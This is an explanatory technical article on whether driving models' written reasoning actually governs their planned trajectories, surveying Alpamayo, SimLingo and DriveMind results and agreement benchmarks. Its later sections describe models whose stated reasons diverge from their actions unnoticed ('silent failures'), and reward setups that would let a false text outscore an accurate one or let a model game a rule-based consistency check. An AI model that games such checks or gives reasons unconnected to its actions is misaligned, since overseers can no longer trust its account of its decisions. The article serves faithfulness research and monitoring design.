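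Human labellers first watch the two seconds before the keyframe and list whatever might affect the driver's decision. Then they watch the six seconds after it, record the first decision the driver made, and write an explanation that uses only causes from their list. They have to prefer the nearest cause, so if a car is third in a queue at a red light, they write that it stopped for the vehicle in front. Another annotator checks every label, and auditors re-examine 10% to 20% of them.

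GPT-5 and similar models wrote most of the labels. Software first classifies the car's recorded motion ten times a second into meta-actions, such as "gentle decelerate", and treats each change of meta-action as a moment of decision. The labelling model receives the video with the car's path, speed and meta-actions. NVIDIA instructs it to take causes only from the two seconds before the moment of decision and to use the six seconds after it to determine what the decision was. The model then ranks the causes and keeps those it judges to have directly influenced the driver. The dataset has 700,000 video segments. NVIDIA considers it essential that humans verify roughly a tenth of such data.

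To check the labels, NVIDIA had GPT-5 answer true-or-false questions about the decision, the causes and the connection between them in 2,000 samples. Its answers matched human graders' 92% of the time. The structured labels scored 132.8% higher than free-form texts on cause and effect. NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, a summary of the Alpamayo platform, lists the automatic labelling pipeline as a component, alongside the models and the simulator.

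### What a label written in hindsight teaches

Limiting causes to the preceding two seconds excludes reasons the driver could not have had, but the labeller still has to guess the actual reason. If a cyclist and a braking van are both in view when the driver slows, the labeller has to choose between them, and the driver may have been looking for a parking space instead. The 92% match measures agreement between outside observers, none of whom knew what the driver was thinking. As in BDD-X, a network trained on these labels learns which reasons an observer would find convincing.

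The decision in the text, like EMMA's meta-actions, comes from the recorded path, so it always matches the trajectory apart from labelling mistakes. The training data contain no scene in which the text gives the decision as "yield" but the car accelerates, and no scene that appears twice with different decisions. As with AutoVLA, training penalizes a network for ignoring the text only when the text adds information that the images and ego history lack.

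That penalty can be small. Suppose that the images and ego history determine the manoeuvre in 80 of 100 scenes, and that drivers divide evenly between two manoeuvres in the other 20. The text states the chosen manoeuvre in all 100. A network that ignores the text has no extra loss in the 80 clear scenes. In each of the other 20, it gives the recorded manoeuvre a probability of 0.5 instead of 1, which adds one bit to its loss, so the average penalty is 0.2 bits per scene. The network also receives the correct earlier trajectory tokens during training, so once the first few show that the car is braking, the text adds little information about the remaining tokens.

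NVIDIA's choice of keyframes probably makes the text more useful than it would be in randomly chosen scenes. Half a second before the driver brakes, the ego history may still show a steady speed, so the network cannot predict the braking from the car's recent motion, but it can still detect the red light in the images.

On the road, the model also writes the text without hindsight, from the same images and ego history that the trajectory decoder can use. In the 20 ambiguous scenes, its text would name the recorded manoeuvre only about half the time.

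NVIDIA acknowledges that training on these examples does not explicitly require the stated reasons and the predicted trajectory to agree, and says this is partly why it later adds a consistency reward.

### One scene with several instructions

Renz and colleagues recognised the same weakness in training data for instructions. If a developer adds "turn left" to a recording of a left turn, the model may be able to infer the turn from the image and never learn to use the words. For their model SimLingo, they created action dreaming, which pairs one scene with several instructions and a different trajectory for each. Because the image doesn't change, only the instruction can determine which trajectory is correct. With four equally likely instructions and four distinct trajectories, a network that ignores the instruction loses two bits per scene, ten times the average penalty in the example above.

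The scenes come from the CARLA simulator, in which a rule-based program acts as the expert driver. To create alternatives, software starts from a saved moment and simulates the car's motion under different actions, while all other road users continue along their recorded paths. The instructions are of five kinds:

- speed up
- slow down
- reach a given speed, chosen at random between 0 and 35 metres per second
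- change lanes, including onto a parking lane or the pavement
- drive towards an object, such as a traffic cone or another vehicle

Some of these would cause a crash, but the model only predicts the trajectory, and the car never follows it. A marker in the prompt determines whether the model should carry out every instruction or refuse unsafe ones. Half of the training samples use these simulated trajectories, and the other half use the expert's driving.

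In a town that the researchers kept out of the action-dreaming training data, SimLingo followed 73% of instructions on average. A version trained only on the simulator's standard navigation commands followed about 25%. (The paper's text gives 28%, but the five rates in its results average 24.5%.) That version succeeded in 56% of "speed up" cases and 3% of lane changes. It had never trained on "speed up", so many of its successes with that instruction probably came from scenes where it would have accelerated anyway. The same must be true of some of SimLingo's successes.

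The criteria are also lenient. A lane change counts as successful if the planned endpoint is closer to the instructed endpoint than to the expert's. But a rise from 25% to 73% is too large for these details to explain, and in some published examples SimLingo plans to accelerate at a red light because it is instructed to. Its trajectory therefore depends on the meaning of an instruction, at least when the marker is on.

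### Does SimLingo also follow its own reasons?

SimLingo normally writes a text about its next action and the reason for it, which Renz and colleagues call commentary, then plans its trajectory with that text among its inputs. The training labels for this commentary have an advantage over Chain of Causation because the researchers could look up which object had determined the expert program's speed, whereas nobody can look up a human driver's reason in this way. The program sets its speed by a formula based on the distance to an object ahead, so if a label gives a red SUV as the reason for slowing, the SUV was the object in that calculation.

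Training on text that faithfully explains the expert's driving doesn't ensure that the student uses that text when it drives. On the expert's drives, the text always matches the trajectory, so SimLingo can learn to produce both from the image without basing the trajectory on the text. Action dreaming keeps the model from ignoring instructions in the prompt in this way, but not from ignoring text that it writes itself.

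Obedience to instructions might carry over to self-written text, since the same network processes both and phrases such as "slow down" occur in each. In 7.5% of the expert samples, the researchers also put the explanatory text in the prompt, where an instruction would go. However, SimLingo can learn from the marker that instructions override the scene only when the marker is on. When the marker is off, it learns to reject unsafe instructions, and so to let the scene override the words.

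Renz and colleagues tested the trained model on 220 short simulated routes, with and without the text it generates. Its driving score was 85.07 ± 0.95 with the text and 84.41 ± 1.76 without it, and it completed 67.3% and 64.8% of routes, respectively, with no infractions. They do not consider the improvement statistically significant, and suspect that reasoning needs training data designed for it.

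The similar scores don't show whether the text affects the trajectory, because the text could change many trajectories without making them better on average. A direct test would replace "slow down" with "increase your speed" in SimLingo's own text while the marker is off. Developers could also extend action dreaming to reasoning by pairing one scene with several self-contained reasons and a matching trajectory for each. This training would make the trajectory depend on the text, but it would also make the car more likely to act on a mistaken reason.

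### Alpamayo-R1's gains

NVIDIA measured the benefit of its written reasons by training three versions of a 0.5-billion-parameter model on the same clips. One learned only trajectories, another learned meta-actions followed by trajectories, and Alpamayo-R1 learned the full reasoning text followed by trajectories. The errors below are for the best of six trajectories over six seconds.

| Version | Ordinary scenes, no route given | Ordinary scenes, route given | Hard scenes, route given |
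|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory only | 0.971 m | 0.834 m | 0.994 m |
| Meta-action and trajectory | 0.988 m | 0.821 m | 0.928 m |
| Reasoning and trajectory | 0.955 m | 0.794 m | 0.868 m |

On hard scenes, reasoning reduced the error by 0.126 metres, or nearly 13%. The version with meta-actions achieved about half of this improvement without giving any reasons. Reasoning helped less over the first three seconds of the plan, where the error on hard scenes fell by 8%, from 0.315 to 0.290 metres.

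Reasoning also helped the larger model more. In ordinary scenes without a route, it improved the 0.5-billion-parameter model by less than 2% and a 3-billion-parameter model by 7%, from 0.976 to 0.908 metres. NVIDIA gives no margins of error for these open-loop results, so the smallest differences could be due to chance in training.

Scoring the best of six trajectories rewards variety as well as accuracy. Alpamayo 1, the released version, writes a separate reasoning text for each trajectory it samples. If one text was "change lane" and another "follow the van", and the trajectories followed them, at least one would be more likely to match the recorded drive. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) describes a redesign in which all the trajectories share a single text, which together with a further optimisation cut the running time by 69%.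 The trajectories remained about as diverse as before, so most of the variety seems to come from the decoder's random noise. Either the separate texts seldom named different manoeuvres, or the trajectories did not follow the differences.

NVIDIA also compared Alpamayo-R1 with the trajectory-only version in closed loop, using 75 difficult simulated scenarios of 20 seconds each.

| Measure | Trajectory only | Alpamayo-R1 |
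|---|---|---|
| Scenarios in which the car left the road | 17 ± 3% | 11 ± 2% |
| Scenarios with a close encounter | 4 ± 3% | 3 ± 2% |
| Distance between events | 0.38 ± 0.04 km | 0.50 ± 0.08 km |
| Distance between events, at-fault encounters only | 0.86 ± 0.11 km | 0.87 ± 0.18 km |

An event is either leaving the road or having a close encounter with another road user. The first row corresponds to a drop from about 13 scenarios to 8. The second corresponds to a drop from three to about two, which is well within the margin of error.

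These are the figures NVIDIA first published, and its accounts of them conflict. NVIDIA's model card for Alpamayo 1.5 still lists a 35% reduction in the off-road rate and a 25% reduction in close encounters, which fits the table. But a revised abstract gives 35% as the reduction in close encounters, and the news article *Training Cars to Reason* gives the close encounter rate as 17% without reasoning and 11% with it.

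The distances suggest that the first version swapped the labels of the top two rows. Leaving out encounters that were not the car's fault raised the trajectory-only model's distance between events from 0.38 to 0.86 kilometres. If close encounters made up only 4 of the 21 percentage points, leaving out all of them would have raised the distance to just 0.47 kilometres. A rise to 0.86 kilometres is easily possible if they made up 17 points.

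The bottom row also affects how to interpret the improvement. All events fell from about 2.6 to 2.0 per kilometre, while events other than rear-end encounters stayed at about 1.2. So almost all of the improvement came from fewer encounters with vehicles approaching from behind. Other vehicles in this simulator replay their recorded movements and cannot brake, so a car that slows down more than the original driver may have an encounter that a real following driver would have avoided. Alpamayo-R1 may have done better mainly by keeping closer to the recorded speed. The margins of error are wide enough that it could also have caused fewer encounters itself, but these results don't show that.

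### DriveMind's null result

Song and colleagues found almost no benefit from reasoning when they trained models on DriveMind, the dataset they built for the ablations described earlier. It covers 61 types of recorded driving scenario. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasons from images, the true positions of nearby objects and the expert's future trajectory. The researchers told it to sound predictive and not to mention the future, and human experts reviewed about a tenth of the samples. DriveMind's texts, like NVIDIA's, therefore explain an action that was already available to the writer.

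The table adds the errors and collision rates over three seconds to the closed-loop scores given earlier. Each row is a separately trained model.

| What the model had | Average error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Images, reasoning and all ego and navigation inputs | 0.33 m | 2.15% |
| No reasoning | 0.33 m | 2.55% |
| No reasoning or images | 0.32 m | 2.45% |
| Reasoning and images, but no history | 0.78 m | 5.09% |
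| Reasoning and images, but no history or current state | 2.04 m | 5.27% |
| Reasoning and images only | 2.26 m | 6.58% |

Removing the reasoning left the error unchanged, while removing the history more than doubled it. The error rose most when the researchers also removed the car's current state, which includes its speed. The model with reasoning had slightly fewer collisions than the one without, but the difference is about 11 of the 2,800 test scenarios and could easily be due to chance. The pattern was the same for a different base model, LLaVA, whose error was 0.34 metres with images and reasoning and 0.31 metres with neither.

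To test how sensitive the trained models were to the ego inputs, the researchers also added a sideways speed equal to a tenth of the car's forward speed to the text input and left the images unchanged. The end of the planned path moved by 8.71 metres in the reasoning model, more than two lane widths, and by 7.58 metres in their version of OmniDrive. Some response is reasonable, since a car with that sideways speed would drift, but the models evidently did not use the images to correct the false reading.

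Song and colleagues conclude that planning relies almost exclusively on the ego and navigation inputs. Their attention measurements are less clear-cut. The table adds a shallow and a middle layer to the final-layer shares given earlier:

| Source | Shallow | Middle | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego and navigation inputs | 11.5% | 17.9% | 27.0% |
| Generated reasoning | 17.1% | 21.1% | 19.4% |
| Images | 2.5% | 2.5% | 1.8% |

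The reasoning received more attention than the ego and navigation inputs in two of the three layers. These figures are consistent with the planner using something in the reasoning text, though not necessarily its meaning.

In another experiment, they applied RL post-training with 1,000 further samples, hoping to strengthen the connection between reasoning and planning. The reasoning model's error rose slightly, from 0.33 to 0.36 metres. They take this as evidence that even RL fails to restore the connection. But the rewards were for accurate positions and speeds and the correct format, and none compared the text with the trajectory. A network could earn all three without using its text, so the experiment doesn't show what rewarding agreement between the text and the trajectory would do.

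NVIDIA's and DriveMind's results conflict less than they seem to, because the test conditions differed. DriveMind's evaluation covers at most three seconds of driving, often in scenes where the car's recent motion is a good predictor of what it does next. NVIDIA evaluated six seconds of driving from moments chosen because the driver was about to make a decision, and its largest gain came in the hardest scenes. Under conditions closer to DriveMind's, reasoning hardly helped NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 either. Over three seconds in ordinary scenes without a route, the reasoning model improved by only about 1%, from 0.282 to 0.279 metres.

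### Separating the text from the training

Both sets of results compare networks with different weights, so they combine two effects. Let S(θ, T) be the driving score of a network with weights θ that writes a text T before planning, and S(θ, ∅) its score when it writes nothing. Let θ_R be the weights after training with reasons and θ_0 the weights after training without them. The comparison then measures

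S(θ_R, T) − S(θ_0, ∅) = [S(θ_R, T) − S(θ_R, ∅)] + [S(θ_R, ∅) − S(θ_0, ∅)]

The first bracket is the effect of generating text while driving. The second is the effect of training on written reasons, which remains even if the network generates no text when it drives.

The second bracket is likely to be positive. A recorded trajectory shows that the driver braked but not which of the many objects in view mattered. To predict the words "a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk", a network has to detect the pedestrian and encode what they are doing. Training on the text adjusts the weights so that the network's internal features contain this information, which the planner can then use directly. ADAPT and Senna both improved in this way.

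Alpamayo-R1's entire gain of 0.126 metres could therefore come from better internal features. *Training Cars to Reason* concludes more broadly that training made the reasoning "both more effective and more interpretable" and that engineers can review it after a mishap to learn why the model made a decision. But driving could improve by the same amount whether or not the decoder used the text, so the improvement cannot support the claim about interpretability.

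Renz and colleagues published all three scores for SimLingo, which is unusual. A version trained only to drive scored 84.67, the full model without its text scored 84.41, and the full model with its text scored 85.07. The first bracket, the full model's score with text minus its score without text, is therefore +0.66. The second, its score without text minus the driving-only score, is −0.26. Both differences are smaller than the variation between training runs, which was as high as 1.76, so neither effect is distinguishable from zero. The second bracket also includes the effects of action dreaming and of training on questions about the scene.

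For DriveMind, only the sum is known, and it is close to zero. The model with reasoning may still depend on its text, because separately trained networks can reach the same score in different ways, as with EMMA's two orderings.

In DriveMind, a model reached the top score without images, so the test leaves little room for information about the scene to improve results, whether it comes from images or text. Even a model that reasoned well and acted on its reasons would probably have shown no advantage.

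Switching off the text in a trained model measures the first bracket directly. The weights stay the same, so they can't explain a fall in the score, but the fall could still be a presence effect.

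## How often the stated manoeuvre matches the planned one

Driving scores don't measure the text, so researchers have also compared the text with the trajectory. They extract a manoeuvre from the text, derive another from the planned positions, and check whether the two match. The measured agreement depends heavily on what counts as the same manoeuvre.

### Turning words and positions into manoeuvres

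To identify the stated manoeuvre, researchers can search the text for phrases such as "slow down" or have a language model classify it. Nguyen and colleagues took a majority vote of three language models, which matched human labels almost perfectly on 200 samples. Researchers usually classify the planned trajectory by setting thresholds for changes in speed and direction. *AnchorReasoning* (2026), a dataset of unusual driving scenes, uses such rules to check its annotations. For example, a path counts as a turn if the car's heading changes by more than 25 degrees. Labels can match without being identical, so "decelerate" matches a trajectory that ends in a stop.

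The meaning of a phrase can depend on the car's speed. Suppose a car is travelling at 0.8 metres per second in a queue that has begun to move, and the model writes "maintain speed to follow lane" but plans a trajectory that speeds up to 1.5 metres per second. A program that compares labels would report a mismatch between "maintain" in the text and "accelerate" in the trajectory. Nguyen and colleagues instead assume that the phrase means building up speed when the car is below 5 metres per second, so they count this pair as agreeing.

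Small speed changes also have two possible labels. A plan to hold exactly 0.8 metres per second counts as maintaining or accelerating, so it agrees with the text as well. A plan to slow to 0.75 counts as maintaining or decelerating, and does not agree. Near a standstill, a difference of 0.05 metres per second can therefore change whether the plan agrees with the text.

Sideways movement causes a different problem, because the trajectory's coordinates are relative to the car's initial heading. A car that stays in its lane for 64 metres round a bend of 300-metre radius ends up about 6.8 metres, or nearly two lane widths, to one side of its original line.

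*Drive the Thoughts* reports a case in which Alpamayo 1.5 wrote "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane", but its trajectory ended 6.58 metres to the right of the initial heading. The lane curved to the right, and the car did nudge left within it, from 0.96 metres right of the lane's centre to 0.54 metres left. An automatic judge rejected the pairing of text and trajectory when it had only the raw coordinates, and accepted it when it also had positions relative to the lane.

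The agreement rate also depends on how plans are averaged. At ten plans a second, a car that waits ten seconds at a red light produces 100 plans, while two seconds of driving at 8 metres per second produce 20. If text and trajectory agree only during the wait, the agreement rate is 83% when each plan has equal weight. Nguyen and colleagues instead give each metre of road equal weight, so the wait counts as one metre and the drive as 16, and the rate falls to about 6%.

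### DriveAlignBench

*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum) relies on human judgement. Its benchmark, DriveAlignBench, contains 150 pairs of text and trajectory that Alpamayo 1.5 generated in a simulator built from recordings of real drives.

Each text was first judged without looking at the trajectory. A text counted as reliable if the scene supported its claims, the manoeuvre was safe, and the reasons justified the manoeuvre. Fifty texts (33.3%) failed. Of these, 43 were poorly grounded in the scene, 7 proposed something unsafe and 6 were incoherent, with 6 failing on two counts. One text justified keeping a distance by citing a vehicle directly ahead that was actually in the next lane. Texts about following a vehicle were reliable in 40 of 52 cases, compared with 16 of 42 for lane changes, which require assessing gaps and lane layout.

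The researchers measured agreement only for the 100 reliable texts, because a trajectory that matches a false text is not reassuring. They counted a mismatch if the trajectory contradicted the stated manoeuvre, omitted it or differed from it materially, for example by only slowing down when the stated manoeuvre was a stop. The trajectory matched the text in 74 of the 100 cases.

Seven of the 26 trajectories that disagreed with the stated manoeuvre were unsafe (27%), compared with two of the 74 that agreed (3%). If safety were unrelated to agreement, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in a thousand. The exact percentages are much less certain because only nine trajectories were unsafe.

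Two of the researchers labelled the pairs. After they practised together on 20, one labelled the rest and the other independently labelled only ten of those. They matched on nine of the ten reliability labels and on all ten labels for both agreement and safety. But if their true match rate were 75%, they would still match on ten out of ten about 6% of the time. On a separate set of hazardous scenes, they matched on only 13 of 19 reliability labels and 14 of 18 agreement labels. The researchers chose the 150 pairs for variety, so 74% is not an estimate for everyday driving.

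Yu and colleagues then tested how well automatic checks could find the 26 mismatches. The simplest check, modelled on the one in NVIDIA's consistency reward, used trajectory thresholds and a list of 200 phrases. The others gave the text and trajectory to an AI judge, with or without positions relative to the lane. The table's last column is the percentage of pairs each check left unflagged.

| Check | Mismatches found (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) | F1 | Resulting agreement rate |
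|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase list and thresholds | 9 | 13 | 0.38 | 78% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, raw positions | 22 | 28 | 0.58 | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, raw positions | 19 | 16 | 0.62 | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, raw positions | 18 | 15 | 0.61 | 67% |
| Jev 1.14, raw positions | 21 | 28 | 0.56 | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, lane added | 23 | 16 | 0.71 | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, lane added | 21 | 7 | 0.78 | 72% |
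| Claude Opus 5.5, lane added | 21 | 4 | 0.82 | 75% |
| Jev 1.14, lane added | 23 | 22 | 0.65 | 55% |

Lane information raised the judges' F1 scores from 0.56–0.62 to 0.65–0.82, mostly by reducing false alarms on curves. The small Qwen model with lane information outperformed Claude Opus 5.5, a frontier model, without it. Part of the gain may come from the instructions, which the researchers also adapted to the lane data. Some errors remained because the judges had no information about other vehicles. For example, Qwen rejected a "keep distance" text because the car sped up slightly, although Qwen had no data on the distance to the vehicle ahead.

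The phrase list gives an agreement rate of 78%, close to the human figure of 74%, but only because its errors nearly cancel out. It missed 17 of the 26 mismatches, and 13 of the 22 pairs it flagged as mismatches were matches. Agreement rates for the same 100 pairs range from 50% to 78% depending on the check, so a rate from an automatic check means little unless people have validated the check.

### Lower agreement in Alpamayo-R1

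That range makes it hard to interpret the much lower figure for Alpamayo-R1 that Mayumu, Deng and Mukala report in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?* (2026). They ran the model three times on each of 100 recorded clips, with a different random seed each time, and analysed the 300 outputs using keywords and thresholds.

One measure, entity fidelity, compares the objects mentioned in the text with the relevant objects in the scene. It divides the number of objects in both groups by the number in at least one, and it averaged 35.3%. A pedestrian counts as relevant within 30 metres ahead of or behind the vehicle and 15 metres to either side. In 94 of the 282 outputs with usable object data, a pedestrian in that area was missing from the text.

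Some of those omissions could be dangerous, but NVIDIA trained the model to name the causes of a decision rather than everything nearby. If the car slows for the vehicle ahead while a pedestrian walks along the pavement and another car drives in the next lane, a text that correctly names only the vehicle ahead scores one third. Invented objects were less common, with 25 instances.

Action fidelity, which compares the stated action with the trajectory, was 49.6%. A separate score for agreement between text and trajectory averaged 0.483. The trajectory matched 62.1% of announced stops and 69.0% of announced decelerations, but all announced lane-keeping and nudging.

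The thresholds probably account for some of the failed stops. A stop counts only if the trajectory ends below 0.5 metres per second. A car that brakes from 15 metres per second at a comfortable 2 metres per second squared is still moving at 2.2 metres per second when the 6.4-second plan ends. The rule for turns is more lenient and requires only a sideways movement of more than a metre in the right direction. The paper gives no rule for lane-keeping or nudging, so those perfect scores are hard to assess.

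The average of 0.483 is also lower than the rate for any of these four manoeuvres. Mayumu and colleagues class 160 outputs (53.3%) as having low consistency but count only 78 mismatches. They don't explain the difference. Texts that state no manoeuvre the rules could check may have received low scores.

They also blurred the front camera images and covered a tenth of their area. In 265 usable comparisons, text and trajectory both changed in 221 cases (83.4%), only the trajectory changed in 38 (14.3%), only the text in 5, and neither in 1. They call the 221 cases faithful and the 38 "silent failures", because someone monitoring the text would not notice that the plan had changed. Random variation may explain part of this result, since a new seed alone changed the text in 88 of the 100 clips. When both outputs changed, the images may also have affected each of them separately.

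### When damaged images change both outputs

The same question arises with a much larger experiment in Priyadershi and Frtunikj's *Lost in Fog* (2026). They ran Alpamayo-R1 on 1,996 recorded clips, first with clean images and then with eight kinds of image damage: four levels of random noise, two levels of fog, darkening and brightening. This gave 15,968 comparisons. They reset the random seed before every run, so sampling could not cause the differences, and counted a text as changed if even one word differed.

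| Text after the images were damaged | Comparisons | Mean trajectory deviation | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10,525 | 4.13 m | 2.16 m |
| Changed | 5,443 | 21.82 m | 15.39 m |

Trajectories therefore deviated 5.3 times as much on average when the text also changed. The figures in metres are not average distances like ADE. For clean positions w_k and positions w′_k after damage, the deviation is

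D = √(Σ_k ‖w_k − w′_k‖²)

The sum covers 64 positions, so dividing D by √64 = 8 gives a typical gap per position of about 2.7 metres when the text changed and 0.5 metres when it did not. Only this reading of D fits, because the clean-image and damaged-image trajectories were each about 2 metres from the recorded drive on average, so they were at most about 4 metres apart on average. The researchers' threshold for an unsafe deviation, a D of 5 metres, corresponds to a typical gap of 0.6 metres.

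A model whose trajectory decoder never used the text could produce the same pattern. Suppose the noise leaves the vehicle ahead visible in 66 of 100 clips. In those clips, the language model generates the same text as before, and the trajectory shifts a little. In the other 34, the noise hides the vehicle, so the language model generates text describing the lane as clear. The decoder, working from the same noisy images, separately plans a trajectory that maintains the car's speed. Large deviations would then coincide with changed texts, even though the text did not affect the trajectories.

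Another result also fits a shared cause. The kinds of damage that changed more texts also moved the trajectories further, with a correlation of 0.99 across the eight kinds, as one would expect if the severity of the damage determined both. Priyadershi and Frtunikj call the link "correlational rather than causal" and suggest that both outputs may draw on the same internal features.

In their follow-up paper, *When and How Severely* (2026), Priyadershi and Frtunikj report that 71% of the changed texts still described the same category of action. At most 29% named a different one, but half of all changed texts came with a trajectory deviation above the median of 15.39 metres. So in at least a fifth of the changed texts, the category stayed the same even though the trajectory deviated by more than 15.39 metres. The categories are broad, and "follow the vehicle" can cover both gentle and hard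 braking, but the damaged images probably affected many trajectories other than through the stated manoeuvre.

*Lost in Fog* also includes an experiment that changes the text directly, by limiting the model to a single token of reasoning. The average error of the planned trajectories against the recorded drive was 2.33 metres with the single token and 2.06 metres with the full text. Generating the text therefore affected the trajectory, though perhaps only because text was present, regardless of its content.

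### Disagreement as a warning

A mismatch can help identify a suspect plan even if the text does not affect the trajectory. If a model writes "stop" and plans to drive on, at least one of its outputs is probably wrong. In DriveAlignBench, Claude Opus 5.5 with lane information flagged seven of the nine unsafe trajectories, but also 18 of the 91 safe ones. That false alarm rate is too high for a car that brakes at every alarm, but might be acceptable for choosing which plans an engineer should review.

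Waiting for two mismatches in a row reduces false alarms. With Qwen as the judge, this raised the share of alarms that were correct from 58% to 88%, but lowered the share of mismatches found from 88% to 60%. DeepSeek took 3.75 seconds per check, so at ten plans a second it could examine only one plan in 38. Jev, which outputs probabilities instead of text, took about 0.1 seconds. Yu and colleagues tested all of this on recorded outputs, so it is not yet known whether acting on the alarms would make driving safer.

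Priyadershi and Frtunikj propose a different alarm, triggered by a change in the text. In their experiment it caught 65% of the large deviations, with false alarms in 10% of the other cases. But the alarm compares the text with one generated from clean images, which a car in fog does not have, so they suggest comparing texts from consecutive moments instead. Alpamayo-R1's text often changes with the random seed even when the images stay the same, so that version would need to distinguish real changes of plan from random rewording.

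An alarm that detects mismatches between the text and the trajectory works only if the two can differ. In a fully mediated model, where the text determines the trajectory, a mistaken "the road is clear" would lead to a trajectory that matched it, and the alarm would not sound. Even in Alpamayo 1.5, five of 15 unsafe trajectories from the hazardous scenes agreed with a reliable text, so a perfect check for agreement would have missed them.

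High agreement, in turn, is weak evidence that the text drives the action. Nguyen and colleagues found more agreement in ORION than in Alpamayo 1.5, although only Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory responded to the meaning of its text. A formal criterion that Mayumu and colleagues propose shows how easily the two ideas become confused. With X for the input, T for the text and A for the trajectory, they define a perfectly faithful model as one for which

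I(T ; A | X) ≈ 0

In a shared-cause model, the text adds no information about the trajectory once the input is known, so the model can meet this criterion exactly. A mediated model can fail it, for example if the same images lead to "stop" in half of the runs and "drive on" in the other half, and the trajectory always follows the text. In that case, the text provides one bit of information about the trajectory beyond what the images provide.

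Repeated runs on identical inputs would therefore be more informative than a single agreement rate. Suppose the planned manoeuvre changes with the text while the images and ego history stay the same, and the decoder's noise is drawn independently of the text. The input then cannot explain why the manoeuvre and text match. Mayumu and colleagues ran each clip three times but do not report whether the trajectories followed the differences between the texts. Repeated runs would also rarely produce a text that contradicts a clear scene, so an experimenter would have to supply one.

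## Rewarding agreement between reasoning and action

Developers can also use RL post-training to make a model's text and trajectory agree, because it scores texts and trajectories that the model itself generates. Supervised fine-tuning only trains the model to continue correct recorded examples, so it doesn't penalize a trajectory that contradicts the model's own text.

### How scores change the model

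For Alpamayo-R1, Wang and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several outputs for the same scene. The model samples K outputs τ_1 to τ_K, each consisting of a reasoning text and trajectory tokens, and each output receives a reward r_i. Training then minimises the loss

L(θ) = −E[ w_i · ( log π_θ(τ_i) − λ_KL · KL[π_θ(τ_i) ‖ π_ref(τ_i)] ) ]

with w_i = exp(βA_i) / Σ_j exp(βA_j) and A_i = r_i − r̄

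Here π_θ(τ_i) is the probability that the current model assigns to output i, and E is the average over sampled outputs. The advantage A_i is the output's reward minus the group's mean reward r̄. β controls how strongly the weights w_i favour the best outputs. At β = 0 all outputs count equally, and at a very high β only the best one counts. The KL term measures how far the model has moved from a reference model π_ref, usually the one that supervised fine-tuning produced, and λ_KL sets the strength of the penalty. This penalty limits the damage when the rewards are noisy or biased.

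All the weights are positive, so the loss favours every sampled output to some degree. But probabilities must add up to 1, so outputs with small weights tend to lose probability to those with large ones.

### Three rewards

The reasoning reward is a grade from 0 to 5. A large reasoning model, such as DeepSeek-R1, receives the latest camera images, the generated text and the reference text for the recorded drive. It gives 5 if the behaviour and causes fully match the reference, 3 if the behaviour is roughly right but the reasons are incomplete or slightly wrong, and 1 if the behaviour is wrong. Wang and colleagues expect such models to be better at checking driving explanations than at writing them.

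The consistency reward is 0 or 1. Software converts the planned trajectory into meta-actions, extracts the intended behaviour from the reasoning text, and compares the two using fixed rules. The reward is 1 only if both speed and steering match. If the software cannot interpret the text, the reward is 0, even if a person would see that the text fits the trajectory.

The reward for trajectory quality has three terms:

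r_traj = λ_L2 · ‖x_pred − x_expert‖² + λ_coll · I[collision] + λ_jerk · J

The three terms are the squared distance from the recorded drive, an indicator that is 1 if the planned path hits something, and the jerk J, which measures how abruptly the acceleration changes. Each is larger for a worse plan, so the λ weights must be negative for the sum to work as a reward.

Suppose a pedestrian steps onto a crossing, and the reference text is "Keep lane and slow down for the pedestrian". The model writes "Keep lane and slow down for the vehicle ahead" and plans to brake in its lane. The text gives the right behaviour but the wrong cause, so it gets a grade of 3, or 0.6 after division by 5. Text and trajectory match on both axes, which adds 1. The car brakes slightly later than the recorded driver did, which subtracts 0.1, so the total is 1.5. The table compares this output with three others, using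 the same invented scale and β = 1. All four texts also include the instruction to keep the lane.

| Text | Trajectory | Grade ÷ 5 | Consistency | Trajectory quality | Total | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Slow down for the pedestrian" | Brakes | 1.0 | 1 | −0.1 | 1.9 | 0.46 |
| "Slow down for the vehicle ahead" | Brakes | 0.6 | 1 | −0.1 | 1.5 | 0.31 |
| "Keep speed, the road is clear" | Keeps speed | 0.2 | 1 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0.13 |
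| "Slow down for the pedestrian" | Keeps speed | 1.0 | 0 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.10 |

Equal weights would be 0.25 each, so training shifts probability towards the two outputs that brake. The car drives on in both remaining cases, but the false text "the road is clear" scores higher than the accurate text in the last row, because a false text gets the full consistency reward as long as the trajectory follows it.

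### Results for the small model

Wang and colleagues tested combinations of these rewards on the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Alpamayo-R1.

| Training | Agreement | Reasoning grade | ADE | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | 0.62 | 3.1 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| SFT, then reasoning reward | 0.53 | 4.5 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| SFT, then reasoning and consistency rewards | 0.85 | 4.5 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
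| SFT, then reasoning, consistency and safety rewards | 0.83 | 4.4 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

With the reasoning reward alone, the text came much closer to the reference, but agreement fell and the trajectory got slightly worse. To average a grade of 4.5, the text must usually give the right behaviour, so the stated manoeuvres had probably improved too. The trajectory should also have improved if it depended strongly on the text, which suggests that it depended little on the text at this stage. This evidence is indirect because RL changed the network's weights as well as its text.

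*DriveMA* reports a similar pattern. RL without a consistency reward lowered agreement between meta-action and trajectory from 91.3% to 88.5%, while RL with one raised it to 98.8%.

In Alpamayo-R1, adding the consistency reward raised agreement to 0.85 and cut the ADE by 9% compared with supervised fine-tuning. In one example, the earlier model wrote that the car would stop at a stop sign and then accelerate, but its trajectory stopped halfway and never moved off. The retrained model's trajectory included both the stop and the acceleration. But close encounters were slightly more common than with the reasoning reward alone, and fell substantially only with the safety reward. NVIDIA's headline improvements of 45% in reasoning and 37% in agreement are for the version without the safety reward. With all three rewards, the improvements were 42% and 34%.

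The agreement score appears to use the same rules as the reward, so some of the improvement may come from the model learning phrases that the rules can parse. *Drive the Thoughts* reconstructed these rules for a later Alpamayo model, and the reconstruction missed most of the mismatches that people found. A model could therefore score well even if its actions often contradict its reasoning.

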